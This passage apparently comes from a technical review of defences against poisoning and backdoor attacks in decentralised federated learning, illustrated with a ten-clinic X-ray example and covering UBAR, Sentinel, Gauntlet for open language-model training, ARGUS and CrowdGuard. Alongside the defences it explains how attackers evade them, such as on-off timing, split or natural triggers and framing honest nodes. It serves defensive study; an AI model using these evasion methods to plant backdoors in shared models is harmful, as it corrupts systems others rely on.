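Estimates from five clinics are also much less reliable than estimates from 20 participants. One clinic could easily hold most of the examples of a class, so the problems that AntiFLipper had under strong skew might appear with much milder skew. A malicious neighbour could make this worse by claiming to have a million X-rays, because its counts would then determine everyone's estimated accuracies. Clinic 5 could limit the weight of any one report, but this would also reduce the influence of large honest clinics.

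The counts would reveal how many pneumonia patients each clinic has. Rahman and colleagues propose, but have not built, a version in which secure aggregation reveals only the totals. Each participant would use the totals to calculate its own residual and report only that number. This would protect the counts, but clinic 7 could falsely report a residual of zero.

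## Testing neighbours' models before merging them

Monitoring the merged model's loss detects an attack only if the loss rises, and some attacks never raise it. In the experiments of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), attackers sent harmful updates in every round, and the shared model's training error still fell until training ended. The finished model, however, made far more mistakes than it would have without the attack. A rule that restores an earlier model after a sudden rise in error would not have been triggered.

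Clinic 5 can avoid this problem by testing models before it merges them. It runs the models from clinics 3, 4, 6 and 7 on its own validation X-rays and compares their losses with its own model's loss. It then rejects the models that do badly or gives them less weight. The neighbours don't report their own performance, so they can't lie about it.

### Rejecting models on a server

The 2019 study tested two early versions of this idea on a server with a small validation set. In loss-based rejection, the server repeats the merge, leaving out one participant at a time, as clinic 5 did to trace its alarm. It then excludes the participants that raise the loss most. The number it excludes is the largest number of attackers it expects. Error-based rejection does the same with the error rate.

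In the main test, 20 of 100 participants were attackers, the task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the server had 100 validation images. The attackers designed their updates to defeat a particular merging rule. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, the median takes the middle value, and Krum picks the single update closest to its peers. The error rates were:

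| Merging rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based rejection | Loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack on trimmed mean and on the median. Error-based rejection was much less effective, and with the median it did more harm than the attack alone because it removed honest participants. One model among 100 barely changes the merged model, and an error rate measured on 100 images can only change in whole percentage points. Many participants therefore probably had the same measured impact, so the server had little basis for choosing between them.

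Neither version helped much with Krum, probably because Krum selects a single participant's model. If the attackers send nearly identical models, leaving one out makes Krum select another of theirs. The loss hardly changes, so no single model appears responsible. Loss-based rejection could also increase the error rate when an attack was weak. Under the attack designed for Krum, trimmed mean had an error rate of 15 per cent without rejection and 18 per cent with it.

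### UBAR

A node in a decentralised network can test its neighbours' models on its own data, whereas a server has to collect validation data. In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this local data in UBAR, a merging rule for decentralised networks.

They also proved that if nodes simply average the models they receive, one attacker can change the models of nodes it has no link to by any amount. In the ten-clinic network, 8 per cent of clinic 7's model reaches clinic 10 after two merges. Clinic 7 can therefore shift clinic 10's model by a chosen amount by shifting its own model 12.5 times as far. The models of clinics 8 and 9, which pass the shift on, would move 2.5 times as far as clinic 10's. If those two clinics tested and rejected clinic 7's model, they would also protect clinic 10.

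In UBAR, each node works as follows:

1. It measures the distance from its own model to each model it receives, and keeps the nearest ones. If it believes that 40 per cent of its neighbours are honest, it keeps 40 per cent of the models.
2. It runs these candidates on its next batch of training examples and keeps those whose loss is no higher than its own model's.
3. It averages the models that are left. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the lowest loss.
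4. It combines the result with its own model, giving each half the weight in the experiments, and takes a training step.

The distance test takes little compute and reduces the number of models the node has to run. The loss test is meant to catch models that an attacker has placed close to the honest ones. Each node measures distance from its own model, not from an average of its neighbours' models, so a majority of attackers can't move the reference point simply by agreeing with one another.

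Guo and colleagues tested UBAR with 30 honest nodes and enough attackers to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the network. The attackers sent random models, reversed the signs of their models' parameters, or designed models to look honest. Of the five defences tested, only UBAR let every honest node learn properly in every case. However, all the data were evenly distributed, and Guo and colleagues expect skewed data to make malicious neighbours much harder to tell from honest ones.

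The rule for when no candidate passes is a weakness, because the node must still accept one. If clinic 5's only candidates were the models from clinics 3 and 7, and both failed the loss test, one of them would still make up half of the merged model. With plain averaging, the two together would make up two fifths.

Testing on training examples avoids setting aside labelled data, but it favours the node's own model, which has probably already trained on those examples. If a clinic has few X-rays, its model may memorise them, and its loss on them would then be close to zero. No honest neighbour's model could match that loss, so the clinic would take a single candidate every time. Testing on separate validation data avoids this problem.

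### Sentinel

Sentinel uses separate validation data and replaces UBAR's pass-or-fail loss test with a weight that falls gradually. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, describe three steps that a node applies to its neighbours' models:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between a neighbour's model and its own, layer by layer, and averages the results. If the average is below a threshold, it drops the model.
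2. It measures the loss of each remaining model on a sample of its validation data, usually at least 300 examples. It averages this with the same neighbour's losses from earlier rounds and converts the average into a weight.
3. It compares the norm of each layer with the norm of the same layer in its own model. If the neighbour's layer is larger, the node shrinks it to match.

The node then takes a weighted average, in which its own model has a weight of 1.

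The first step probably catches only drastic changes, because it compares whole models and not updates. The third step limits attackers who enlarge their models to gain influence. It multiplies an oversized layer by the node's own norm divided by the neighbour's. (The printed algorithm has this ratio upside down, which would shrink small layers and leave oversized ones alone.)

The weight in the second step is

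weight = exp(−(neighbour's mean loss − own mean loss) / own mean loss)

The node sets the weight to 1 if the neighbour's model does better than its own, and to 0 if the formula gives a value below a threshold. Before applying that threshold, some examples are:

| Own mean loss | Neighbour's mean loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

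A gap of 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.82 when the node's own loss is 0.5, but to 0.37 when that loss is 0.1. The test therefore becomes stricter as training lowers the node's loss. It becomes more lenient if the loss rises, so an attack that gets through once may make the next one easier.

Averaging a neighbour's loss over past rounds makes its weight steadier but slower to respond, which an on-off attacker could exploit. Suppose a neighbour's loss is 0.5 for nine rounds, the same as the node's own, and the neighbour then sends a model with a loss of 1.5. Its mean loss rises only to 0.6, so the harmful model gets a weight of 0.82 instead of the 0.14 it would get without averaging.

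Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel on ten nodes, each linked to all the others, with 10, 50 or 80 per cent of them poisoned. They used three image datasets, a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment and a dataset of shopping records. They reported results as F1 scores, which combine a model's precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect model.

Sentinel did very well on evenly distributed data. When attackers added noise to their models, its F1 score was never more than 0.04 below what plain averaging scored without an attack. When attackers gave their examples random labels, it was the only defence that kept its attack-free score on every dataset, even with 80 per cent of nodes poisoned. It also kept out backdoors almost perfectly on four of the five datasets. This is surprising for a test on clean data, but planting the backdoors may have made the models worse on clean data too, as it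 did in the BaFFLe experiments.

On skewed data, Sentinel did considerable damage when there was no attacker at all. With a Dirichlet α of 0.5, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.941 | 0.963 | 0.894 |
| Clothing images | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.599 | 0.636 | 0.448 |
| Tweets | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.666 |
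| Shopping records | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.652 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is about three times the spread that Feng and colleagues report for each score, so it is unlikely to be chance. They attribute the losses to Sentinel's filtering, which can misclassify honest but unusual models as attacks. Robust merging doesn't always lower scores this way. Trimmed mean lost almost nothing, although Krum scored even lower than Sentinel on CIFAR-10, at 0.375. When attackers randomised their labels on skewed data, Sentinel was among the worst methods.

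Feng and colleagues varied the number of attackers but not the network. With every node linked to nine others, even a strict filter usually leaves some honest models to merge. Clinic 5 has only two honest neighbours, and losing either would cost it half of the useful information it receives. (*SENTINEL* (2026) is a different method with the same name, for training in which participants hold different parts of one language model.)

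### Telling unfamiliar data from a bad model

A neighbour's model can have a high loss because it is bad, or because its training data contained nothing like the tester's data. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*, try to recognise the second case with a system called Murmura. Its models output an amount of evidence for each class, and the uncertainty for K classes is

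uncertainty = K / (K + total evidence)

For an X-ray with two possible classes, this could give:

| Evidence for "pneumonia" | Evidence for "clear" | Uncertainty | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.10 | Familiar and easy |
| 9 | 9 | 0.10 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Unfamiliar |

A node runs each neighbour's model on its own validation data and gives less weight to models with high average uncertainty. An ambiguous X-ray doesn't count against a neighbour, but an unfamiliar one does. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, give the basic score as

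score = (1 − mean uncertainty) × (w × accuracy + 1 − w)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters. There is a further penalty if the uncertainty is above a threshold.

Murmura aims to give each device a model suited to its own user, so it deliberately excludes honest neighbours whose data is very different. It is less suitable for detecting malice, because the neighbour's own model produces the evidence. An attacker could train a model to output very high evidence for every input. If w is 0.5, a model that is always wrong but has almost no uncertainty scores about 0.5, while an honest model with 80 per cent accuracy and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores at most 0.36.

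Vaishnav and colleagues also have nodes reject any model whose norm is more than five times that of their own, and any neighbour that lies about which nodes it is linked to. They simulated 100 moving devices learning to recognise physical activities from sensor data, which was divided among the devices with a Dirichlet α of 0.5. Between 10 and 80 per cent of the devices were attackers that sent noise and lied about their links.

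The most useful comparison in this study is with devices that train alone, because a device can always ignore its neighbours and a defence that does worse is not worth having. On the first of two datasets, training alone gave an accuracy of about 92 per cent. UBAR fell below this when more than half the devices were attackers, and fell to 22.5 per cent when 80 per cent were. The cause is unclear, because even then around ten of the roughly 50 devices in range of each device were honest.

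The new method reached 96.0 per cent with 10 per cent attackers, so the devices benefited from their neighbours. With 50 per cent attackers, it reached 88.0 per cent, which is worse than training alone. Vaishnav and colleagues write that only their method beat training alone at every share of attackers, but by their own figures this is not true on this dataset.

The study also provides little evidence about the validation test, because the attack was crude. The noise had a standard deviation of 10, and the network had nearly 180,000 parameters, so a poisoned model had a norm of about 4,200. A trained network of this size would normally have a norm in the tens. The norm check alone could have caught every attacker, and Vaishnav and colleagues didn't test the validation score without it.

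### Scoring strangers in language-model training

The largest real-world use of these tests is in training language models with volunteers. On the Templar network, anyone with suitable hardware can join a training run without approval and earn cryptocurrency for useful updates. This gives many people a reason to submit updates that look useful but take little work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the system used to choose which updates to merge and whom to pay.

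All participants hold the same model. In each round, they train it on text and upload compressed updates. A validator then applies one participant's update at a time and measures

loss score = loss before the update − loss after a small step along the update

Both losses use the same random sample of text. A positive score means the update helps. The step is smaller than the one used in training because larger steps gave noisier scores and inconsistent rankings.

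The scores still varied widely between rounds, even for a participant that did nothing differently. Rankings within a round were more consistent, so Gauntlet uses a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In the first live run, the validator compared five participants per round, and each participant's rating rose or fell according to its rank. The 15 participants with the highest overall scores then had equal weight in the merge.

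Checks that need less computation cover many more participants. A participant fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is out of date. The validator checks the copy by comparing two values from each block of parameters with its own. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row would reduce that part to 24 per cent of its original value.

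In simulations, the ratings distinguished an ordinary participant from one that processed twice the usual amount of data and from one that was three rounds behind. Lidin and colleagues didn't measure how many malicious participants Gauntlet catches. They acknowledge that some may go unnoticed, and that one very large update could do damage before the sender's rating fell. Gauntlet therefore scales all updates to the same norm before merging them.

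### Can the loss show what a participant trained on?

Updates on Templar are public, so a participant could copy someone else's and collect the reward. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant different text each round. The validator calculates the loss score on both the assigned text and random text. It records +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps more on the random text, and keeps a running average of the results.

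A participant that trains on its assigned text should have an average above zero. If its update helps more on the assigned text in 70 per cent of tests, the average is about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a participant ignores the assignment, its update should help more on the assigned text in only about half the tests, so its average should be close to zero. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the participant's rating, so a copier's score is close to zero.

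Lidin and colleagues explain why they expect these results but don't test them. Their simulations cover the ratings but not the comparison of assigned with random text, so the paper doesn't establish that this comparison can show what a participant trained on.

Even if the comparison works as intended, it can only show that the assigned text was probably part of the training data. Gauntlet rewards participants for processing extra data, but the comparison doesn't reveal what those data were, and they could include poisoned text. A participant might also copy another's update and add a little training on its own assigned text. Since the validator records only which score was higher, not by how much, a small advantage on the assigned text might be enough.

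Clinics couldn't use this comparison anyway, because it requires the validator to have the participant's training data, and theirs is private. Templar's training text is public, which also gives validators an almost unlimited supply of test data. Its participants' data are not skewed, because each participant is assigned a random portion of the same collection. The clinics' data are skewed, and their validators have limited test data.

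The clinics' models also differ, which makes testing harder. An early version of Gauntlet allowed participants' models to drift apart, and Lidin and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the drift. They now consider it critical to keep the models identical. Gauntlet also relies on something close to a server, because the validator with the most money at stake publishes the list of participants to merge.

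Gauntlet has since worked at a much larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The model did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre in 2023.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet merged 16.9 of them. Gauntlet merged at most 20 updates per round and excluded some for poor quality or suspected copying, so the difference is not a count of attackers. Nobody knows how many of the excluded or merged participants were acting in bad faith, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can be calculated. The result shows that open training can produce a good model with these checks in place, but not how much the checks contributed.

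### The cost of testing every model

In Sentinel's experiments, testing models took far less computation than training them. A node that tests nine neighbours and itself on 300 examples each makes 3,000 predictions per round, and in the same round it trains three times on about 5,000 photographs. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction, so testing adds about 7 per cent to the computation used for training.

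Testing takes much more computing time if nodes merge after every batch of training examples, as in UBAR. Guo and colleagues found that a training step took 0.04 seconds and a UBAR merge took 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for plain averaging. UBAR was still about eight times faster than a decentralised version of Krum, which compares all the neighbours' models with one another. Merging once per round instead of once per batch would avoid most of the extra time.

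The total amount of testing also grows quickly with the number of links. If every node tests every other node, ten nodes run 90 tests per round and 100 nodes run 9,900. Vaishnav and colleagues limit each device to five collaborators. In *PoCQ* (2026), each participant tests only some of the others and publishes evidence that the rest can recompute or challenge. This method took half as long as the next fastest and 92 per cent less time than one in which validators retrain the models they assess.

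### Small validation sets

A small validation set can make one good model look worse than another by chance. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but their losses on a single X-ray typically differ by 0.4 in either direction. The average difference would typically be about 0.02 over 300 X-rays, but about 0.07 over 30. If clinic 5's own loss is 0.1 and a neighbour's model looks 0.07 worse by chance, Sentinel reduces that neighbour's weight to about 0.5. Averaging over rounds would help little if the clinic used the same 30 X-rays each time.

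However many examples a node tests on, UBAR will reject a neighbour's model that is exactly as good as the node's own about half the time, because its measured loss will happen to be higher. Allowing a small margin above the node's own loss would prevent most of these rejections, but an attacker could use the same margin to do a little damage in every round.

### Rare but valid data

Even with large validation sets, neighbours would probably give less weight to the model from clinic 9, the specialist lung centre. Suppose its model has a loss of 0.10 on X-rays with pneumonia and 1.00 on clear ones. At clinic 10, 60 per cent of validation X-rays are clear, so the model's average loss is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.64. If clinic 10's own loss is 0.30, Sentinel gives clinic 9's model a weight of 0.32, although it may be the best model in the network at recognising pneumonia.

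Testing each class separately would reveal that strength, but a clinic that relabelled healthy X-rays as "pneumonia" could again produce similar results. AntiFLipper's class-adjusted residual wouldn't distinguish the two clinics either, because it corrects for an unusual class mix in the test data, and here the unusual mix is in the training data.

Clinic 10 could instead test the average of its own model and clinic 9's. UBAR and Sentinel test each neighbour's model alone, but a clinic uses only the merged model, and averaging two related models can give a lower loss than either model alone. Clinic 9's model might therefore fail when tested alone but still improve the merged model. Loss-based rejection and Gauntlet already measure this kind of effect. But averaging also dilutes a harmful model, which makes it harder to notice.

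No version of the test can measure performance on cases the tester doesn't have. If clinic 9 treats a rare fungal pneumonia that clinic 10 has never recorded, a model that recognises the disease won't score any higher at clinic 10 for doing so, and clinic 10 wouldn't notice an attack on that diagnosis. Feng and colleagues suggest adapting Sentinel's thresholds to how much the nodes' data differ, but thresholds loose enough to accept clinic 9's model would also admit more attackers. Adding public X-rays of the rare disease to all the clinics' validation sets would help with both problems, provided the clinics knew in advance which diseases to include.

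## Finding backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

Clinic 7's model could pass all the performance checks that clinic 5 has run so far. Clinic 5 has 200 validation X-rays, 100 of them showing pneumonia, and none has a white square in the corner. The results might be:

| Test | Clinic 6's model | Clinic 7's model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 200 X-rays | 180 | 180 |
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.30 |
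| Pneumonia X-rays classed as "clear" after adding the square | 5 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Clinic 5 can run the first two tests but not the third, because it doesn't know about the square. Clinic 7 trained its model on ordinary X-rays as well as stamped ones, so the model learned to classify ordinary X-rays correctly.

In an experiment on photographs in *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), a backdoor with an attack success rate of 80 per cent lowered accuracy only from 62.0 to 61.5 per cent.

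BaFFLe and Sentinel caught some backdoors because planting them also changed the model's results on clean data. An attacker can reduce that side effect by penalising changes to the model during training. When Rieger and colleagues tried this against BaFFLe, the backdoor reached a success rate of 80 per cent. However, they gave BaFFLe only 30 clean rounds to learn from, starting at round 100, so they switched it on much earlier than its designers had.

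### How far one attacker's backdoor spreads

Biswas and colleagues placed one attacker in a network of 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, and trained the network on skewed CIFAR-10 data. Without a defence, the average attack success rate rose above 60 per cent at honest nodes and above 80 per cent at the attacker's direct neighbours.

The backdoor's average success rate was still 55 per cent when honest nodes rejected half of the attacker's updates, and 34 per cent when they rejected three quarters. When the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, the success rate fell by only about 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, then rose quickly once the attacker resumed. A detector therefore has to catch most malicious updates, preferably early.

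### Recovering the trigger from a model

ARGUS, the detector that Biswas and colleagues designed for networks without a server, searches each received model for a small pattern that forces one label. To look for a pattern that forces "clear", clinic 5 would do the following with clinic 7's model:

1. Take a few X-rays that show pneumonia and calculate, for every pixel, the gradient of (score for "clear" − score for "pneumonia"). This measures how much a small change to that pixel would push the model towards "clear".
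2. Average the gradients over the X-rays. The result is a first guess at the pattern, with a mask that limits which pixels it can use.
3. Adjust the pattern in a few steps so that it forces "clear" more reliably.
4. Add the pattern to validation X-rays and flag the model if it forces "clear" on more than half of them.

Clinic 5 then repeats the search for "pneumonia" and keeps whichever pattern works better. If there are more than two labels, it tries each of the other labels as the starting label in step 1 and keeps the one with the strongest gradients. The search needs little data; in the experiments, each node used at most one validation image per class.

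The search also flags many honest models, because small changes to an image can fool most image classifiers. Skewed data make this worse. Clinic 9's model already tends to predict "pneumonia", so a weak pattern may be enough to force that label. When nodes rejected every flagged model, they discarded 43.5 per cent of all updates on unskewed data and 82 per cent on strongly skewed data. A perfect filter would have discarded about 14 per cent. The backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on strongly skewed data was 13 points lower than with a perfect filter.

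### Comparing patterns with the sender's other neighbours

To remove these false alarms, ARGUS compares the patterns that different nodes recover from the same model. Clinics 6, 8 and 9 also received clinic 7's model, so clinic 5 requests the patterns they recovered from it. If the model has a backdoor, the patterns should all be concentrated in the corner where the white square goes.

Now suppose clinic 10 wrongly flags clinic 9's model. Clinics 1 and 8 also have that model, but it contains no trigger to find. The patterns they find instead depend on their own X-rays, so those patterns should look scattered and unrelated to each other.

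Two patterns from the same trigger can differ by a few pixels, so ARGUS keeps the strongest 5 per cent of pixels in each and calculates their structural similarity. This measure compares brightness, contrast and arrangement within small windows of the image, and equals 1 for identical patterns.

Biswas and colleagues set the similarity threshold by simulation. They generated 10,000 pairs of unrelated random patterns and chose the value that only 1 per cent of pairs exceeded. This takes a few seconds and needs no training data, only the image size, the settings of the similarity measure and a rough description of the network. The threshold was 0.42 for CIFAR-10. With two attackers among 16 nodes, other thresholds gave these results:

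| Threshold | Updates rejected | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reject every flagged model) | 75.7% | 1.1% | 45.3% |
| 0.27 | 37.7% | 1.5% | 44.1% |
| 0.42 | 13.3% | 2.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.57 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 55.3% |
| 0.72 | 8.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% |
| 1 (no defence) | 0% | 79.0% | 45.0% |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that moderate errors in the threshold do little harm. This holds for a threshold of 0.57, but lowering it to 0.27 reduced accuracy by ten points.

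The simulation also worked badly for handwriting, where ARGUS rejected 27 to 40 per cent of honest updates. The false patterns must therefore have resembled one another more than the simulated ones did. Accuracy hardly fell, probably because the task was easy enough to learn from fewer updates.

### Confirmations and trust

A node rejects a flagged model only if enough of the sender's other neighbours recovered a similar pattern. Most of the experiments required one confirmation. Requiring more confirmations makes it harder for attackers to frame an honest node by reporting false patterns, but also makes real backdoors harder to confirm, because attackers can reply that they found nothing.

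In one test, four of eight nodes were attackers and every node was linked to all the others. ARGUS required three confirmations, so an honest node could reject an attacker's model only if all three other honest nodes agreed. ARGUS caught just 16.4 per cent of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 26 per cent.

The attackers in these tests tried to frame honest nodes with random patterns. They might do better by running the search on an honest node's model and reporting the result, which could be closer to what other nodes find. If one confirmation is enough, a single convincing report would get an honest node rejected.

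Each node also keeps one of three states for every neighbour:

- **Trusted:** the node merges the neighbour's models unless ARGUS rejects them.
- **Suspected:** after two rejections in a row, the node stops merging the neighbour's models but continues to test them.
- **Ejected:** if ARGUS rejects another model within the next three rounds, the node ignores the neighbour permanently. Otherwise, the neighbour becomes trusted again.

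On CIFAR-10, ARGUS wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest updates. If rejections are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.011², or about 0.012 per cent, and the chance of at least one more in the next three rounds is 1 − 0.989³, or about 3.3 per cent. The chance of both is about 4 in a million for any given starting round, so the chance of ejecting an honest participant over 50 rounds is at most 0.02 per cent. ARGUS caught 80 per cent of malicious updates, so under the same assumption an attacker had less than a 0.01 per cent chance of avoiding ejection for 50 rounds. Rejections in the experiments were slightly correlated from round to round, but both chances stay below 1 per cent after allowing for this.

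A node can also eject an honest neighbour that has absorbed the backdoor. Biswas and colleagues intend this, because the neighbour would otherwise keep spreading the backdoor.

### How well ARGUS works

The main tests had two attackers among 16 nodes. The attackers knew how ARGUS worked and vouched for each other.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ARGUS | Accuracy, perfect filter | Accuracy, ARGUS |
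|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong skew | 78.0% | 6.9% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, moderate skew | 72.4% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Handwriting | 99.8% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 46.9% | 0.0% | 48.2% | 43.3% |

ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70 per cent to below 7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and handwriting data. On TinyImageNet, the backdoor was weaker even without a defence. Accuracy was always within five points of that achieved with a perfect filter.

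Multi-Krum, which drops the models farthest from the others, stopped the backdoor equally well on handwriting and TinyImageNet. On skewed CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 15 to 18 per cent. Biswas and colleagues think it did well elsewhere because the attackers never merged their neighbours' models, so their own models drifted away from the rest. This drift also harmed ordinary accuracy, which fell to 43.2 per cent on moderately skewed CIFAR-10 when there was no defence. An attacker that merged normally would stand out less, but merging would also weaken its backdoor.

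The main drawback of ARGUS is computing time. Rounds took 3.7 times as long on handwriting and 9 times as long on TinyImageNet, because ARGUS runs a separate search for every label. Clinics with only two diagnoses as labels would need far fewer searches. Sending the patterns added only about 0.1 per cent to the network traffic on CIFAR-10.

ARGUS doesn't help with clinic 3, because that clinic's scrambled labels don't create a trigger. It also needs each neighbour's individual model, so it can't run under secure aggregation.

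### Too few honest witnesses

ARGUS fails locally when an attacker has only one honest neighbour, because no other node can confirm what that neighbour finds. In one test, the attack success rate at such a neighbour was 15.8 per cent, compared with an average of 5.4 per cent across honest nodes.

The effect was much larger in a ring, where each node has only two neighbours. Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers side by side, which left each with one honest neighbour. Attack success was 48.5 per cent at those two honest nodes, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent at the other honest nodes. In the clinics' network, clinic 9 would be in this position if clinics 5, 6 and 8 were all working with clinic 7.

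### Moving or splitting the trigger

The shape and position of the trigger also affect attack success. On CIFAR-10, it reached 10.3 per cent with a central square, 12.1 per cent with two separate lines and 13.1 per cent with a central cross. ARGUS caught 99.3 per cent of the malicious updates that carried the cross, so the few it missed may have been enough to produce that success rate.

Attackers can try to make honest nodes recover different patterns. Biswas and colleagues tested this by moving the trigger to a random position every round. Without a defence, the moving trigger succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 per cent for a fixed one. ARGUS reduced the moving trigger's success rate to 1.7 per cent. An attacker could also send each neighbour a model with a different trigger. To detect this, Biswas and colleagues suggest that neighbours exchange hashes, which are short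 codes calculated from the models they received. Different models would almost certainly give different hashes.

In a distributed backdoor, each attacker trains on only one piece of the trigger. Earlier studies credited the split with making backdoors stronger and harder to detect, but they compared several attackers holding pieces with one attacker holding the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies and carried out 875 training runs on systems with a server, including comparisons that held the number of attackers constant. They found that most of the reported advantage came from having more attackers.

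Splitting the trigger didn't help updates get past the server's filters. On CIFAR-10, for example, FLTrust accepted 58.2 per cent of malicious updates trained on pieces of the trigger and 63.5 per cent of those trained on all of it.

For models trained on pieces of the trigger, however, the best single piece typically worked 86 per cent as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19 per cent for models trained on the whole trigger. Testing only the whole trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works after a defence. Lian, Zeng and Wang checked 15 papers for tests of single pieces and found none.

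A trigger split across the four corners of the image was also harder to remove. After repair with Neural Cleanse, which recovers a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for the complete one. Their success rates had been only 7.1 points apart before the repair. Split triggers could also be a problem for ARGUS, although Lian and colleagues didn't test this method. If a model responds to several corners separately, two neighbours might each recover a different corner and fail to confirm each other's finding.

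### Natural features as triggers

A trigger can be something that already appears in some images. In *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), attackers trained their models to classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The other participants had no such photographs. In a similar attack, clinic 7 could relabel as "clear" only the pneumonia X-rays that show a curved spine.

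ARGUS probably couldn't find this backdoor, because no small patch makes a straight spine look curved. Biswas and colleagues leave such triggers for future work. ARGUS probably couldn't find attacks like WaNet either, which slightly warp the whole image.

A clinic that has treated patients with curved spines could test the model on their X-rays separately, if it thought to. Training on correctly labelled examples also weakens the backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attack became less effective as honest participants held more of the unusual examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

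Rejecting unusual updates can exclude honest participants whose data would help. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes to ten honest participants, and Krum never selected any of their updates.

### Inspecting hidden layers

CrowdGuard looks for unusual activity inside a model, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger. Its standard test used a natural feature, in which cars in front of striped backgrounds activated the backdoor. In each round, a server sends all the new models to the participants, who inspect them as follows:

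1. Each participant runs its own data through every new model and through the shared model from which they all started. It records the output of every layer.
2. It measures how far each new model's outputs differ from the shared model's.
3. It divides these differences by the corresponding differences for its own new model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign.
4. It summarises each model's results as a single number and tests whether the numbers are spread differently above and below the median.
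5. If they are, it splits the models into two clusters and discards the smaller. It repeats the test until no significant difference remains.
6. It votes on each model, and the server combines the votes.

Step 3 makes small differences easier to see. Suppose that, at one layer, a participant's own model differs from the shared model by 2.0, an honest neighbour's model by 2.2 and a backdoored neighbour's by 3.0. Dividing each neighbour's difference by the participant's gives 1.1 and 1.5. Subtracting one leaves 0.1 and 0.5, a fivefold gap, and squaring these gives 0.01 and 0.25, a 25-fold gap.

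With nine attackers among 20 participants, CrowdGuard found every malicious model and rejected no honest ones. It did equally well when ten participants, four of them attackers, each held a different class of photographs. The exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when CrowdGuard accepted every model, although the backdoor had no effect at that stage. However, much of the evidence comes from single rounds, and Rieger and colleagues tested only two image datasets.

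CrowdGuard would be hard to use without a server. Its participants all compare the new models with the same starting model, but here each clinic starts from its own merged model. Clinic 5 also has only five models to compare, including its own. That leaves two above the median and two below, far too few for a reliable statistical test.

The voting also works only if most voters are honest. CrowdGuard keeps the models private by inspecting them in protected areas of the participants' processors, but a dishonest participant can still supply false test data. Inspecting 20 models took 29.5 seconds in a protected area and 12.8 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor.

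### Why no detector can be perfect

Wang and colleagues proved that one general form of backdoor detection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every instance of it efficiently. In this form, the detector is given the correct output for every possible input and must decide whether the network always produces it.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied by setting variables to true or false. Each condition involves up to three variables. Wang and colleagues convert the list into a network that should always output zero. Any combination of values that satisfies every condition makes the network output one, so it acts like a trigger. An efficient way to detect every such trigger would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem efficiently.

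This result concerns the worst case, and the task it considers is stricter than the one clinic 5 faces. In the proof, any wrong output counts as a backdoor, even an ordinary mistake on an image that no patient could produce. Clinic 5 mainly wants to know whether some small pattern makes the model miss pneumonia on many real X-rays. A search for such patterns can work on most of the models that attackers actually train, even if it fails on some specially constructed ones.

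A second result concerns detectors that follow gradients, as ARGUS does. Wang and colleagues construct two functions that differ only in a tiny region of possible inputs. A version of their example is:

f(x) = 0

g(x) = max(0, average pixel value − 3/4)

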